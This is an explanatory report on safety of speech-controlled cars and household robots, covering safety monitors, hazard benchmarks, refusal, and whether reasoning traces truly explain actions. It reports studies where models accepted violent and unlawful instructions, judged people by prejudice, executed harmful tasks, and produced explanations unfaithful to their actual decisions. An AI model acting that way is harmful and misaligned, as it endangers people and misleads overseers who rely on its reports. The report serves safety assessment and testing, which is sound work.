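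The same arithmetic shows why "turn right here" often comes too late. A car might take a tight corner at 5 metres per second. Including the half-second delay, slowing to that speed from 13.9 metres per second takes about 49 metres with gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, and 21 metres with hard braking at 6. If the passenger speaks 30 metres before the corner and the assistant takes 1.5 seconds to understand, only 9 metres remain, which is too few even for hard braking, so the car should drive on and offer the next turning.

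Checking the stopping distance does not protect the cyclist beside the car, so before a turn the monitor also has to check the strip of road that the car is about to cross. Suppose the car needs two seconds to cross the cycle lane and the cyclist is riding at 5 metres a second. She covers 10 metres in that time, so if she is within 10 metres of the crossing point, the two may collide and the monitor should block the turn. This check doesn't involve interpreting speech, and its result would be the same if nobody had spoken. Letting the assistant override it would defeat the monitor's main purpose.

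A language model that stops a robot when it detects a person is a weaker safeguard. Google reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when someone comes near and resumes work only once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this kind of stopping as research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), also advises against using the model for safety-critical work, such as transportation. Such a model is therefore inadequate as the only protection in a car or robot.

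Test records should show which part of the system prevented an accident. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI, describes a scheme for grading physical consequences that separately records the state of independent safety mechanisms. If a safety monitor stops the car just before it hits a cyclist, the monitor has passed the test but the controller has failed it. A maker that reports only that no collision occurred hides how often the monitor had to intervene.

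### Confirming, acting and refusing

The car keeps moving during a spoken confirmation, so it cannot ask about every turn. For a turn that passes the physical checks, it can switch on the indicator, mark the chosen place on the screen and give people a moment to cancel. A machine should ask explicitly before it does something that would be hard to undo, such as throwing papers away or letting a stranger into the house. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends clarifying questions for machines that act in the physical world, because a misunderstood objective can cause physical harm. But the machine should not ask about everything, because people soon learn to say yes without listening.

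The wording of the confirmation question also matters. A passenger can catch a mistake if the assistant asks "the driveway after the red van?", but "turn right here?" only repeats the ambiguity. Testers should therefore check whether people notice a wrong interpretation when the machine reads it back, as well as whether the machine asks for confirmation.

A machine that refuses a request also needs a safe alternative action. The car can decline the turn by staying in its lane and telling the passenger why. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil cannot simply freeze or let go. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) argues that a robot must suppress a prohibited action at any stage of a task and replace it with an action suited to its current state. A test that gives the forbidden order only while the robot is empty-handed will miss this problem.

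### Dangers that speed and distance do not reveal

A robot can move slowly, keep clear of everyone and grip gently while it hands a child a glass of bleach. It exceeds no physical limit, so the safety monitor does not intervene. This is a semantic hazard because the danger depends on what the liquid is and who is about to drink it.

Makers can guard against some semantic hazards with physical limits. Rachman and colleagues imagine a future care home staffed partly by robots, and a request for a bath that is "nice and toasty". A language model may misjudge what that means for a frail person, but a valve can cap the water temperature regardless. Engineers should add such limits wherever they can, but they cannot list every dangerous combination of objects and people in a home, and the remaining cases require judgement.

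*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents the ASIMOV benchmark, built at Google DeepMind to test that judgement. A model proposed risky changes to ordinary scenes of homes and offices, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made them. The model then wrote instructions with good, neutral or bad consequences. Another part of the benchmark used injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. People labelled 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions or actions in the validation set. A smaller, hand-made part has instructions whose safety depends entirely on the picture, such as "place finger under this".

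The researchers also tested "robot constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language that the software adds before each question to the model. They generated most of the rules automatically from imagined accidents, then had a model look for cases where a rule gave a bad result and amend the rule. For instance, Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the model changed it to require the least harm. This process raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, higher than the results with human-written constitutions or with none.

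Even at that level, the model's judgments differed from people's on about one instruction in six. Some of the differences are a matter of taste, because the labels cover what people find desirable as well as what injures them. The stronger argument for a constitution is that owners can read and edit it. A factory can require its robots to freeze when people approach, while a hospital needs robots that work close to people. But a model still has to apply the written rules. Sermanet and colleagues proposed a physically independent "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reached the robot's body, though they did not build one. It would have the same role as a Simplex monitor but not the same guarantee, since nobody can yet prove that a language model will judge a scene correctly.

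*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 pictures with physical constraints. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. Judging how an action would change the risk was harder, and the best score was 74%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also did much worse on videos than on text.

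The picture test comes closest to a robot's work. The model receives a rule about the robot's body, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kilograms, and must point to the objects it can safely handle. Models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases, and the best models had the most trouble with rules about grippers. In the video test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment for preventing an injury was off by an average of 0.75 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 10 metres.

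Companies have since released stronger models, so these scores are more useful as a list of weaknesses than as a current ranking. Some of the weaknesses look fixable. When Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 more examples, with written reasoning about each object, it broke fewer constraints than any of the major models. Smaller models, which makers prefer because they run fast on the machine itself, generally did worse than large ones, so a buyer should ask for results from the exact model in the machine.

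Google's ASIMOV-Agentic test, which Parada introduced in July 2026, measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe calls to a movement model, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when unsure. It covers the step just before a plan becomes a movement, which earlier question-and-answer tests left out. Google also says ER 2 beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. These are the company's own results, and they cover only the planner, not the movement model it calls.

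### Prejudiced and unlawful requests

A physically safe movement may still be wrong because of whom it affects. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested several highly rated language models on decisions a robot might face among people, such as how close to stand, which facial expression to show and how to help in a rescue or at home. Models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "european" or "able-bodied".

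The researchers also gave the models dangerous, violent and unlawful instructions in unrestricted language. Every model failed the evaluation, and models accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids and to commit sexual predation. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and answered in text, and their successors may well refuse more of these requests. A maker should have to show this by testing its own machine, including with the same request about people of different ages, disabilities and ethnic groups. It can also exclude a whole class of requests by never letting the robot sort people by character, since a household robot doesn't need to decide which visitor looks trustworthy.

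Bias can also affect the safety monitor. Azeem and colleagues cite earlier audits in which person detectors on social robots were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. Even a monitor that calculates correctly cannot brake for a cyclist the sensors fail to detect. An assessor should ask for detection rates for each group, not just an average.

### Refusing in words and in movement

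To refuse a request, a robot must keep its arm from carrying it out, whereas a chat assistant only has to write a sentence. The evidence that good verbal judgement carries over into movement is weak.

Robots rely on locations in a picture to know where to reach. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers when they gave a location with their answers in sentences, using three sets of harmful requests, including the 164 constraint cases from ASIMOV-2.0. Every model refused substantially less often when the answer was a location. Adding a written safety instruction gave small and inconsistent gains, and it made one model, Qwen3-VL, refuse 43.7% of the harmless questions in one set.

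Planning models show a similar gap between noticing a danger and avoiding it. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that the most cautious of eight household agents in one benchmark rejected only 10% of explicitly hazardous tasks. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 had the highest success rate as a planner, yet 40.99% of its runs completed the task unsafely.

*IS-Bench* (2025) found that telling agents to reason about safety first raised one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety scores from 30.3% to 62.9%, although the agents completed fewer tasks. The agents could follow explicit safety rules, but their main weakness was recognising risks unaided. This limits the value of confirmation, because a robot is unlikely to ask about a danger it does not recognise.

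Many movement models produce only movements, so they cannot refuse a request. Karne and Balaji (2026) found in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* that a movement model in a simulated kitchen completed its tasks about 95% to 97% of the time, whatever harmful purpose the request stated.

Safety is hard to measure because a robot that fails a dangerous task may simply be clumsy. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore paired each dangerous task with a safe one that needs almost the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a cooktop or on a tray. They trained four movement models on safe tasks only and tested them on ten such pairs early and late in training. As the models became better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. On a pair involving pouring and electronics, one model, π0, completed neither version at first, but by the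 end it completed the safe one in 24% of runs and the dangerous one in 18%. Tests on a physical robot arm showed the same problem.

The researchers also recorded how far each attempt got, noting when the robot's hand came within 10 centimetres of the relevant object and when the movement became nearly impossible to undo. A robot that carries the power bank to the cooktop and drops it at the last moment has failed at the task but has not refused it. Assessors should ask for this kind of record, because without it a low rate of completed harm can reflect a weak grip that the next update may fix.

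Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, a separate vision-language model judged the task at the start and about every 20 steps, and could hold the robot still. This method missed whatever the model failed to recognise. In the second, they added examples of refusal to the training data, but the robot learned to react to superficial features and confused safe and dangerous scenes that looked or sounded alike. Either method is probably better than nothing. A maker that uses one should report how often the robot wrongly refuses safe tasks as well as how often it refuses dangerous ones, because a robot that never moves would score perfectly on the second measure alone. *RoboSafe* (2025), which describes a guard for household agents, measures both refusals and completed tasks.

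### Rare errors in a large fleet

A small error rate can still produce many errors when millions of people use the same software. Assume that a car misunderstands one spoken command in 10,000, and assume that people give each car five commands a day. Neither figure is a measurement. The number of cars is better founded, since it comes from Tesla's count of paying FSD customers, though some of them may never receive spoken driving commands. With 1.7 million cars:

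1,700,000 × 5 × 1/10,000 = 850 misunderstandings a day

That comes to about 310,000 a year. Most would lead to a missed turning or an annoyed passenger. If we also assume that one in a thousand coincides with a danger that both the driver and the monitor miss, there would be about 310 dangerous events a year. The errors would also cluster. If a software update caused cars to misread a common phrase, every car that received it would make the same error, and a car that stored a misheard request as a lasting preference could repeat the error every day.

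If testers observe no errors in *n* independent commands, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of one error in 10,000 therefore takes roughly 30,000 commands without a single misunderstanding. At five commands a day, one car would need more than 16 years to reach that number, but a thousand test cars could do it in six days. A demonstration with a few dozen successful requests provides almost no evidence of an error rate this low.

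### Free commands or a short menu

Free-form speech is useful because people do not have to remember a list of commands. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* presents the ability to redirect a robot without technical language as one of the model's strengths. The benefit is greatest for people who cannot see a screen, use a button or speak the manual's language fluently. Free-form speech also lets people report things no designer anticipated. A passenger who shouts that a child has run behind the car, for example, should not have to find the approved phrase.

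A short menu of commands, such as a robot's fixed list of skills, is easier to test, and engineers can set limits for each action and block everything else. Azeem and colleagues similarly write that, if nobody can show a general model to be safe with unrestricted language, it may be better to validate robots for particular operating conditions. But even a short menu can allow unsafe actions, because a command like "Put this object on that surface" covers a cooktop as well as a tray. To be narrow in practice, a menu must also limit the objects, places and people to which each command can apply.

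Carmakers can let passengers use any words they like but allow the language model to pass on only a few requests, such as turning at a named place, stopping at the next safe spot or changing the destination. The controller can reject any of these requests, and the safety monitor checks the result. People can deliberately talk some robots into causing harm, and a short list of possible actions limits what they can achieve. The restriction makes a car only slightly less useful, because a passenger can sensibly ask it to do only a limited number of things.

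The same approach reduces a household robot's usefulness more, since people buy one for the variety of things it can handle. Until movement models refuse dangerous tasks far more reliably, makers should prevent spoken requests from making the robot handle medicines, cleaning chemicals, blades or hot surfaces, and then allow these one at a time as tests justify it. This will disappoint some owners, particularly those who need help with cooking or medicines and would benefit most from it.

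## Checking whether the machine's explanation is true

Suppose a car brakes on a quiet street, and its assistant says a pedestrian was about to step off the kerb. The pedestrian may have caused the braking, or the controller may have reacted to a shadow while a language model generated the most likely reason from the same camera image. The driver hears the same explanation either way. If it is wrong, he may trust the car to detect pedestrians when it does not, and engineers may look for a fault in the wrong place.

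### Where an explanation comes from

The oldest method adds a separate model that describes the behaviour. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim and colleagues used one network to predict a car's acceleration and changes of course, and another to write sentences about them. They distinguished rationalisations, which justify the behaviour afterwards, from introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state to report what led from input to behaviour. To make their explanations introspective, they tied the writing network to visual attention, which marks the parts of the image that influence the output.

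This narrowed down where a reason could come from, but not which reason the network would give. The network learned from BDD-X, a collection of almost 7,000 dashboard videos of people driving, with annotators' descriptions of what each car did and why. One car, for instance, is described as slowing down because it is about to merge onto a busy highway. Since these are reasons that onlookers attributed to human drivers, a network trained on them learns to give reasons that sound right to people. Nobody could label the driving network's own reasons because nobody knew them.

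LINGO-1, a 2023 model from the British company Wayve, commented on driving scenes and answered questions about them but did not drive. Wayve's LINGO-2, from 2024, produced both commentary and a driving path. When both come from the same model, they can depend on the same internal features, but they don't have to, so the commentary may not give the actual reason for the path. Tesla's Reality View raises the same problem with pictures, because a pedestrian shown on the screen is not necessarily why the car slowed down.

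A vision-language-action model can instead write a reasoning trace first, then compute the movement with the trace as part of its input. The trace can therefore influence the movement, and a tester can edit the trace to see whether the movement changes. According to reports from last December, Waymo avoids the problem by telling its ride assistant not to comment on the driving.

### How NVIDIA trained Alpamayo to give reasons

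NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo writes a short reasoning trace and then plans about six seconds of driving. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), earlier training data contained many poor explanations. Some gave vague advice to be cautious or cited the sunny weather. Others cited events that had not happened yet, because the annotators had watched the whole video.

NVIDIA's labelling method, called Chain of Causation, usually starts from a moment about half a second before the car changes its behaviour. The annotator first watches only the two seconds before that moment and lists what could matter, such as a stopped lorry or a red light. The annotator then watches the next six seconds and chooses what the car did from a fixed set of options, with at most one decision about speed and one about steering. The written trace may use only causes the annotator listed in the first step, plus the route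 and traffic rules.

NVIDIA built a set of 700,000 video segments this way. Models such as GPT-5 labelled most of it, and people labelled or verified about a tenth. An automatic grader scored the structured traces more than twice as high as free-form ones for valid cause and effect. The grader agreed with human graders 92% of the time. As in 2018, the reasons are those of an onlooker, because the annotators inferred them from a recording.

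Training has three stages. The model first learns to produce paths as a series of accelerations and curvatures, then to imitate the traces together with the recorded paths. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it produces several answers for the same scene, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score combines a grade for the trace, a check that the trace and path agree, and penalties for paths that lead to collisions, are jerky or stray from the recorded one.

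A large reasoning model grades each trace from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference trace. The agreement check uses simple rules. Software converts the planned path into basic motions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and looks for the intended behaviour in the trace. The model being tested gets 1 if the two agree on both speed and steering, and 0 if they disagree on either or if the software cannot find a recognised decision in the trace.

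| Training | Grade of the trace (0 to 5) | Traces that agree with the path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With a reward for the trace | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With rewards for trace and agreement | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With rewards for trace, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the trace, the traces earned much better grades but agreed with the path less often than before. An assessor should therefore give little weight to a maker's claim that experts or language models rate its explanations highly. Adding the agreement reward raised consistency from 62% to 85%. NVIDIA reports this 23-point gain as a 37% improvement because 23 is 37% of 62.

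Agreement improved, but with all three rewards, about one trace in six still disagreed with the path. The score also appears to use the same rules as the reward, so part of the gain may come from traces that the software can parse more easily. These results are for a version with only 0.5 billion parameters.

In one of NVIDIA's examples, the model trained by imitation alone wrote that the car should slow down, stop and then accelerate at a stop sign, but its planned path stopped halfway and never moved on. After training with the agreement reward, the path followed the whole sequence.

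Alpamayo can also plan a sensible path without using the trace, because the small network that computes the path receives features from the camera images and the car's recent motion as well as the trace. A trace written from the same images will usually agree with that path, so consistency can be high even if the trace had no influence on it.

### What makes an explanation faithful

Suppose a car brakes at a red light behind another car. Its trace gives the red light as the reason, but the controller has learned to brake whenever the car ahead does. The trace is consistent with the action, and it may also be useful if learning to write such traces improved the model's driving. But it is not faithful, because the controller is responding to the other car and will not brake for a red light when no car is ahead.

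Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a formal version of this distinction. They call reasoning functional if it improves the machine's performance and faithful if it reflects how the machine chose its action. Reasoning can have either property without the other. They then describe an ideal faithful driving model as a chain:

*o* → *z*₁ → *z*₂ → *z*₃ → *a*

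Here *o* is the observation (the camera picture), *z*₁ a description of the scene, *z*₂ a justification, *z*₃ the chosen manoeuvre and *a* the path. Starting from *o*, the model derives each step only from the one before it.

The chain leads to a test. A tester overwrites the chosen manoeuvre, for instance changing "lane keeping" to "turn right", and lets the model continue. In a faithful model, the new path depends only on the new text:

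*P*(*a* | do(*z*₃ = turn right), *o*, *z*₁, *z*₂) = *P*(*a* | *z*₃ = turn right)

The word "do" means that someone has set the value from outside. The equation requires the car to plan a right turn as if it had chosen one itself, whatever the earlier steps contained. If the car keeps to its lane instead, some information reached the path without passing through the trace. A tester can also overwrite an earlier step, such as the justification. The model must then choose a new manoeuvre based on the new justification, and the path must follow that manoeuvre.

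This standard is too strict for a real car if taken literally. "Turn right" does not specify the distance to the kerb, so a path computed from those words alone would be dangerous. A workable version requires the trace to determine the manoeuvre but lets the car use its camera to work out the exact path.

Faithfulness can also conflict with safety. If a tester changes "wait for the pedestrian" to "drive on" in the car's trace, a perfectly faithful car drives at the pedestrian. A car that stops anyway is less faithful but safer. So testers should measure faithfulness with pairs of manoeuvres that are both safe, and rely on the safety monitor to protect against a wrong trace.

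Overwriting the trace is hard to build into training, so Foutter and colleagues use five simpler checks that compare parts of the output:

- Does the scene description match the camera picture?
- Does the justification follow from the scene description?
- Does the manoeuvre follow from the justification?
- Does the path carry out the manoeuvre?
- Does the path also fit the justification directly?

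A trace passes only if all five answers are yes. If each check passes 95% of the time and the failures are independent, the share that passes everything is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.774

or about 77%. The true share could lie anywhere between 75%, if no trace ever fails two checks, and 95%, if the same traces fail all five. A maker who reports only that every check passes 95% of the time has left this open.

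A trace that passes all five checks may still be unfaithful. In the red-light example, the light is red, a red light justifies stopping, the chosen manoeuvre is to stop, and the path stops. The trace passes every check, although the car was responding to the brake lights ahead. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model must pass the checks if the checkers are perfect, but a model can also pass them while computing its path in a way the trace doesn't describe.

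### What testers found in driving models

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the intervention test. They built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 driving samples with written reasoning, and used it to train models that write a reasoning trace and then plan a path. Each model received camera images and text giving the car's speed, recent positions and route. Because the set keeps these inputs separate, the researchers could remove any of them and retrain the models. They scored the planned paths from 0 to 100.

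| Model | Score over 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| Trained with every input and with reasoning | 92.56 |
| Same model, with its stated decision replaced by an incompatible one | 92.39 |
| Same model, with pictures from a contradictory scene | 92.36 |
| Trained without camera pictures or reasoning | 92.92 |
| Trained with pictures and reasoning, but without speed, positions or route | 54.56 |

Replacing the decision had almost no effect, so the path did not depend on it. The model that received no images did as well as the others. Over three seconds, most cars continue what they are doing, so a model can score well by extending their recent motion.

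The researchers also made the model's text slightly false by adding a sideways drift of a tenth of the car's speed, which the pictures contradicted. A car travelling at 10 metres a second would end up 3 metres to the side after three seconds if it followed this figure exactly. On average, the model's planned end points moved more than twice as far as the false figure implied. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model without driving training, also followed the false figure, though less strongly. When the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movement, a model wrote a correct justification for turning one way but planned a turn the other way in every sample tested.

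A weakness of the swapped-decision test is that it changed only the final decision and left the model's own scene description and analysis in the trace, so the path could have followed those instead. But a model trained without any reasoning scored just as well, so the trace probably had little effect. These research models had strong hints about their recent motion, and the result may not hold for every driving model. However, Alpamayo also receives its recent motion, and its high consistency does not rule out that it relies on that motion rather than on its reasoning.

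Foutter and colleagues tested Alpamayo more directly by comparing its output on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two reasoning traces differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. The researchers separately measured which path was closer to the recorded one. Paths improved most reliably where the new trace was better, but they often improved even where the trace had stayed the same or become worse.

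The researchers call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, and 200 samples in six categories are hardly enough to support a stronger claim. The audit shows that better driving does not guarantee truer explanations, but it does not establish that Alpamayo ignores its reasoning traces.

They then trained a critic model, Pinocchio, to apply the five checks automatically. Its training labels came from a larger model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which labelled 40,000 traces, including some the researchers had deliberately corrupted. On 100 traces that four people also labelled, Gemini's labels matched the majority's 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. The researchers used Pinocchio's verdicts as a reward for training a driving model.

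On about 20,000 German scenes that the model had not seen, 61.4% of its traces passed all five checks. The figure was 57.5% for a model whose reward, much like Alpamayo's, came from a judge comparing its traces with reference traces, and 43.4% for one trained only to reduce path error. The reported gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences. They came with an average path error about 4% higher than that of the model trained on path error alone.

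Nearly four in ten traces from the best model therefore failed at least one check. Multiplying the model's five pass rates predicts that only 34% of traces would pass every check, so the failures must cluster in the same traces. An assessor should count the traces that pass every check instead of estimating their share from the separate pass rates. Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the results, which may favour a model trained on its labels.

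In the last experiment, Gemini edited dangers such as fires, oncoming cars and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. It then judged whether each model's trace and path responded to the danger, and whether the two were consistent. The Pinocchio-trained model succeeded on the combined measure in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5, a later version, in 4.6%. The claim of 1.6 times the responsiveness comes from these figures, but they amount to about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

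The Pinocchio-trained model's path responded to the danger in about 21 scenes, but its trace did so in only 12. In at least nine scenes, the car reacted to something its trace did not report. Alpamayo 1.5 had the opposite problem with one of the cyclists, when it wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down. None of the models had been trained on artificial pictures, so the test is weak evidence of how well they drive on real roads.

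### Robots that write one plan and carry out another

A robot can write a correct plan and still do something else. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the robot model π0 to write a plan before each stage of a task. On one set of familiar tasks, its plans were always right, and most failures came from the movements. For example, when the plan was to pick up the soup, the arm might pick up the cream cheese.

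Their remedy works while the robot is running. After the model writes a step of its plan, it generates ten possible movement sequences, and a simulator predicts how each would end. A vision-language model compares each predicted final picture with the written step, and the robot carries out the first sequence whose predicted result matches the step. On familiar tasks, this raised the success rate by 8%, to between 94% and 97%. On new combinations of learned skills, it beat earlier methods by up to 15%. When the background and camera position changed, the robot still failed more than half its tasks, though it did much better than the alternatives.

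All these tests took place in simulation, and the robot predicted each outcome with a copy of its own simulated world, so its predictions were nearly perfect. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy, and errors in either would let bad movements through. Checking ten candidates took 347 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a household robot picking up a tin but too slow for a braking car.

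Besides measuring consistency, this check makes the written plan affect what the robot does. The robot discards movements that don't fit the plan, so changing the plan changes which movement it carries out, even if the model that proposed the movements made little use of the plan. But the check also enforces a bad plan, because it selects movements only by whether they achieve what the plan describes. It can't select a good movement if none of the ten candidates is good, and the vision-language model sometimes misjudges small contacts between the gripper and the object.

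Wulff and colleagues train a robot model to write descriptions that better fit its movements, whereas Wu's method picks movements to fit the words. Their scoring model learns which descriptions fit which movements. They have the robot model produce several pairs of description and movement, score them, and use the best and worst pairs to train the part that writes the descriptions. Accurate descriptions may be enough for an accident investigator, but a person who wants to stop a robot after reading its plan needs the movements to follow the words.

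### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

On a powerful workstation chip, Alpamayo takes 99 milliseconds to process a scene and plan a path, and 70 of those milliseconds go to writing a reasoning trace of about 40 tokens. A slower in-car chip would take even longer, so makers have a strong reason to drop the trace.

*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) gives another reason, arguing that language is too coarse for controlling movement. A step such as "put the cup in the sink" covers many short segments of movement, and the words contain little about where the hand should be next. The paper's model reasons in a small set of vectors, which it uses to generate the movement and never turns into text.

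On two physical robots, the method raised average success on parts of tasks by 40.4% and 26.3% over the robot model π0.5. In a simulated test with changed objects, positions and instructions, the average score rose from 58 to 64. The largest gains came when objects had moved or the goal had changed, so the vectors probably contain something useful about the task.

The researchers call this reasoning verifiable because, during training, a second copy of the model has to use the same vectors to predict the right movements. The second copy's parameters are a running average of the first's. This shows that another model can use the vectors, but it doesn't let a supervisor check the reasoning or learn what the robot is going to do or why.

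One proposal is to train another model to translate such vectors into sentences. A simpler version, called a probe, only looks for particular facts, such as whether the vectors distinguish a left turn from a right one. But the translator can go wrong in the same way as the captioning models of 2018, by learning to write what a robot would plausibly be thinking in a given scene while making little use of the vectors. A probe may find information that is present in the vectors but has no effect on the movement.

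The intervention test works here as well. A tester can alter the vectors until the translation changes from "left" to "right" and see whether the robot goes right. If it doesn't, the translation is no better than a guess. Until a maker can show that its robot passes this test, an assessor should treat a robot that reasons in vectors as giving no explanation. The same applies to the latent vector in Figure's Helix.

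### Why keep an unfaithful trace?

An unfaithful reasoning trace may still be useful, because it can make the machine drive better. With reasoning, Alpamayo's path error over six seconds in difficult scenes fell from 0.99 to 0.87 metres, about 12%. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the car left the road in 11% with reasoning, compared with 17% without it. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error. An NVIDIA test car also drove through city streets without human intervention.

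The improvement seems to conflict with DriveMind, where reasoning added nothing. The length of the prediction may explain part of the difference. In Alpamayo's difficult scenes, the gain was about 8% over three seconds and larger over six. A car's recent motion predicts its path well for the next few seconds but less well after that, so information about the scene is more useful for longer predictions. But the trace itself may not have caused the improvement. Training on the traces may have taught the network to detect traffic cones, and it might then steer round them regardless of what it writes.

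Traces can also help engineers find faults. Before reinforcement learning, Alpamayo described one construction site as ordinary traffic and overlooked the barriers. An engineer who reads such a trace has reason to check how the model handles barriers, even without knowing whether the trace affected the path. A mismatch between trace and path is also useful, because at least one of them must be wrong. A maker can have the car log every mismatch or slow down when one occurs.

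These are good reasons for a maker to keep unfaithful traces in training and debugging, but they do not justify presenting a trace to the driver as the reason for what the car did. An investigator should not rule out a fault in the controller because its trace sounds sensible. If a machine fails the tests below, its maker should call the trace a commentary.

### A test procedure for assessors

For most of this procedure, the maker has to provide a simulator and a way to edit the trace, because an outsider cannot change the trace inside a sealed product. The assessor should run each scene many times, since these models can produce different answers to the same scene. The limits below are proposals, not an established standard.

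1. **Find out when the words appear.** The assessor asks which inputs the path computation uses and records when the model finishes the explanation and the path. The machine fails if the explanation comes after the path but the maker presents it as the cause.

2. **Check the facts.** The assessor runs about 300 independent scenes with known contents and compares them with the explanations. The machine fails if it justifies braking, turning or driving on with something that is not there. If no explanation out of 300 does this, the assessor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

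3. **Compare the words with the movement.** People who did not work on the machine judge whether each path carries out the stated manoeuvre and fits the justification. They should include rare scenes and count the traces that pass every check. The machine fails if it announces that it will stop or give way and then does not. For less serious mismatches, the assessor and the maker should agree on a limit before the test.

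4. **Change the stated manoeuvre.** In scenes where turning right and keeping to the lane are both safe, the assessor overwrites the trace with each option, including any earlier text that would contradict it, and measures

   *E* = *P*(car turns right | trace reads "turn right") − *P*(car turns right | trace reads "keep lane")

If the car turns right in 19 of 20 runs with the first text and 1 of 20 with the second, *E* is 0.9. A value near zero means that the trace has almost no effect on what the car does, and anything clearly below 0.9 should count as failure. The assessor also rewords the trace without changing its meaning, and the machine fails if this changes the manoeuvre.

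5. **Change the stated cause.** If the car moves into the next lane because of a fallen tree, the assessor removes the tree from the scene. The machine fails if the car still changes lanes, or if the trace still mentions a tree. The assessor then restores the tree and removes other objects one at a time. If the car brakes "for the red light" but stops braking when the car ahead disappears, the explanation left out the real cause, and the machine fails.

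6. **Give it false motion data.** The assessor adds a small sideways drift to the reported speed, or mirrors the recent movement, and leaves the camera pictures unchanged. The machine fails if the path follows the false data while the trace describes the true scene. Makers should expect this test to be hard, since the DriveMind models did very badly at it.

7. **Repeat the tests on the product as sold.** A maker may compress the model to fit the car's chip, or let it skip the trace when time is short. The assessor therefore runs steps 2 to 6 again on the released version and after every update that changes the model. The machine fails if its results fall below the agreed limits, or if it shows the driver an old trace as the reason for a new action.

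## Measuring how voice and explanations affect the person supervising

A driver using FSD has to catch the mistakes the software still makes. The owner of a household robot has a similar job if she must press stop when it picks up the wrong bottle. Watching a machine that is nearly always right is tedious. A friendly voice that gives a sensible reason for every manoeuvre may convince people that they no longer need to watch, or it may alert them to a problem they would have missed. Researchers often study this by asking people how much they trust the machine, but the answers do not show whether they would step in.

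### Trust that matches the machine

Calibrated trust means that people rely on a machine as much as its reliability justifies. If a car handles clear motorways well but often misses debris at night, a driver with calibrated trust watches more closely after dark. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) describes the two kinds of mismatch as overtrust and undertrust. A driver who overtrusts the car lets it hit the debris, while one who undertrusts it keeps braking for things it has already handled and may cause a rear-end collision.

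More trust is not always better, because an explanation that makes every driver more trusting could make a car that needs supervision more dangerous.

### Three early experiments

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested which spoken messages help a driver. Sixty-four students drove a simulated car that braked by itself for obstacles but left the steering to them. Before it braked, they heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both in one sentence, or nothing.

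Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. Hearing only the reason made no difference compared with hearing nothing. The researchers suspect that hearing "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention even to the steering, which was still their job.

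This was the only one of six driving measures to show a significant effect, so it could be a chance finding. Koo and colleagues also write that the fuller message made drivers anxious, but by their own description of the scale, the scores indicate the opposite. The automatic braking never failed, so the experiment could not show whether explanations help people catch errors. Nissan supported the research, according to the paper's acknowledgements.

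A voice can also change how people react to a crash. In *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), 100 people used a simulator set up as an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or the same self-driving car with a name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. The experimenter read almost the same script aloud to people in the unnamed self-driving car, so both self-driving groups received similar information. Another vehicle then pulled out and hit the participants' car.

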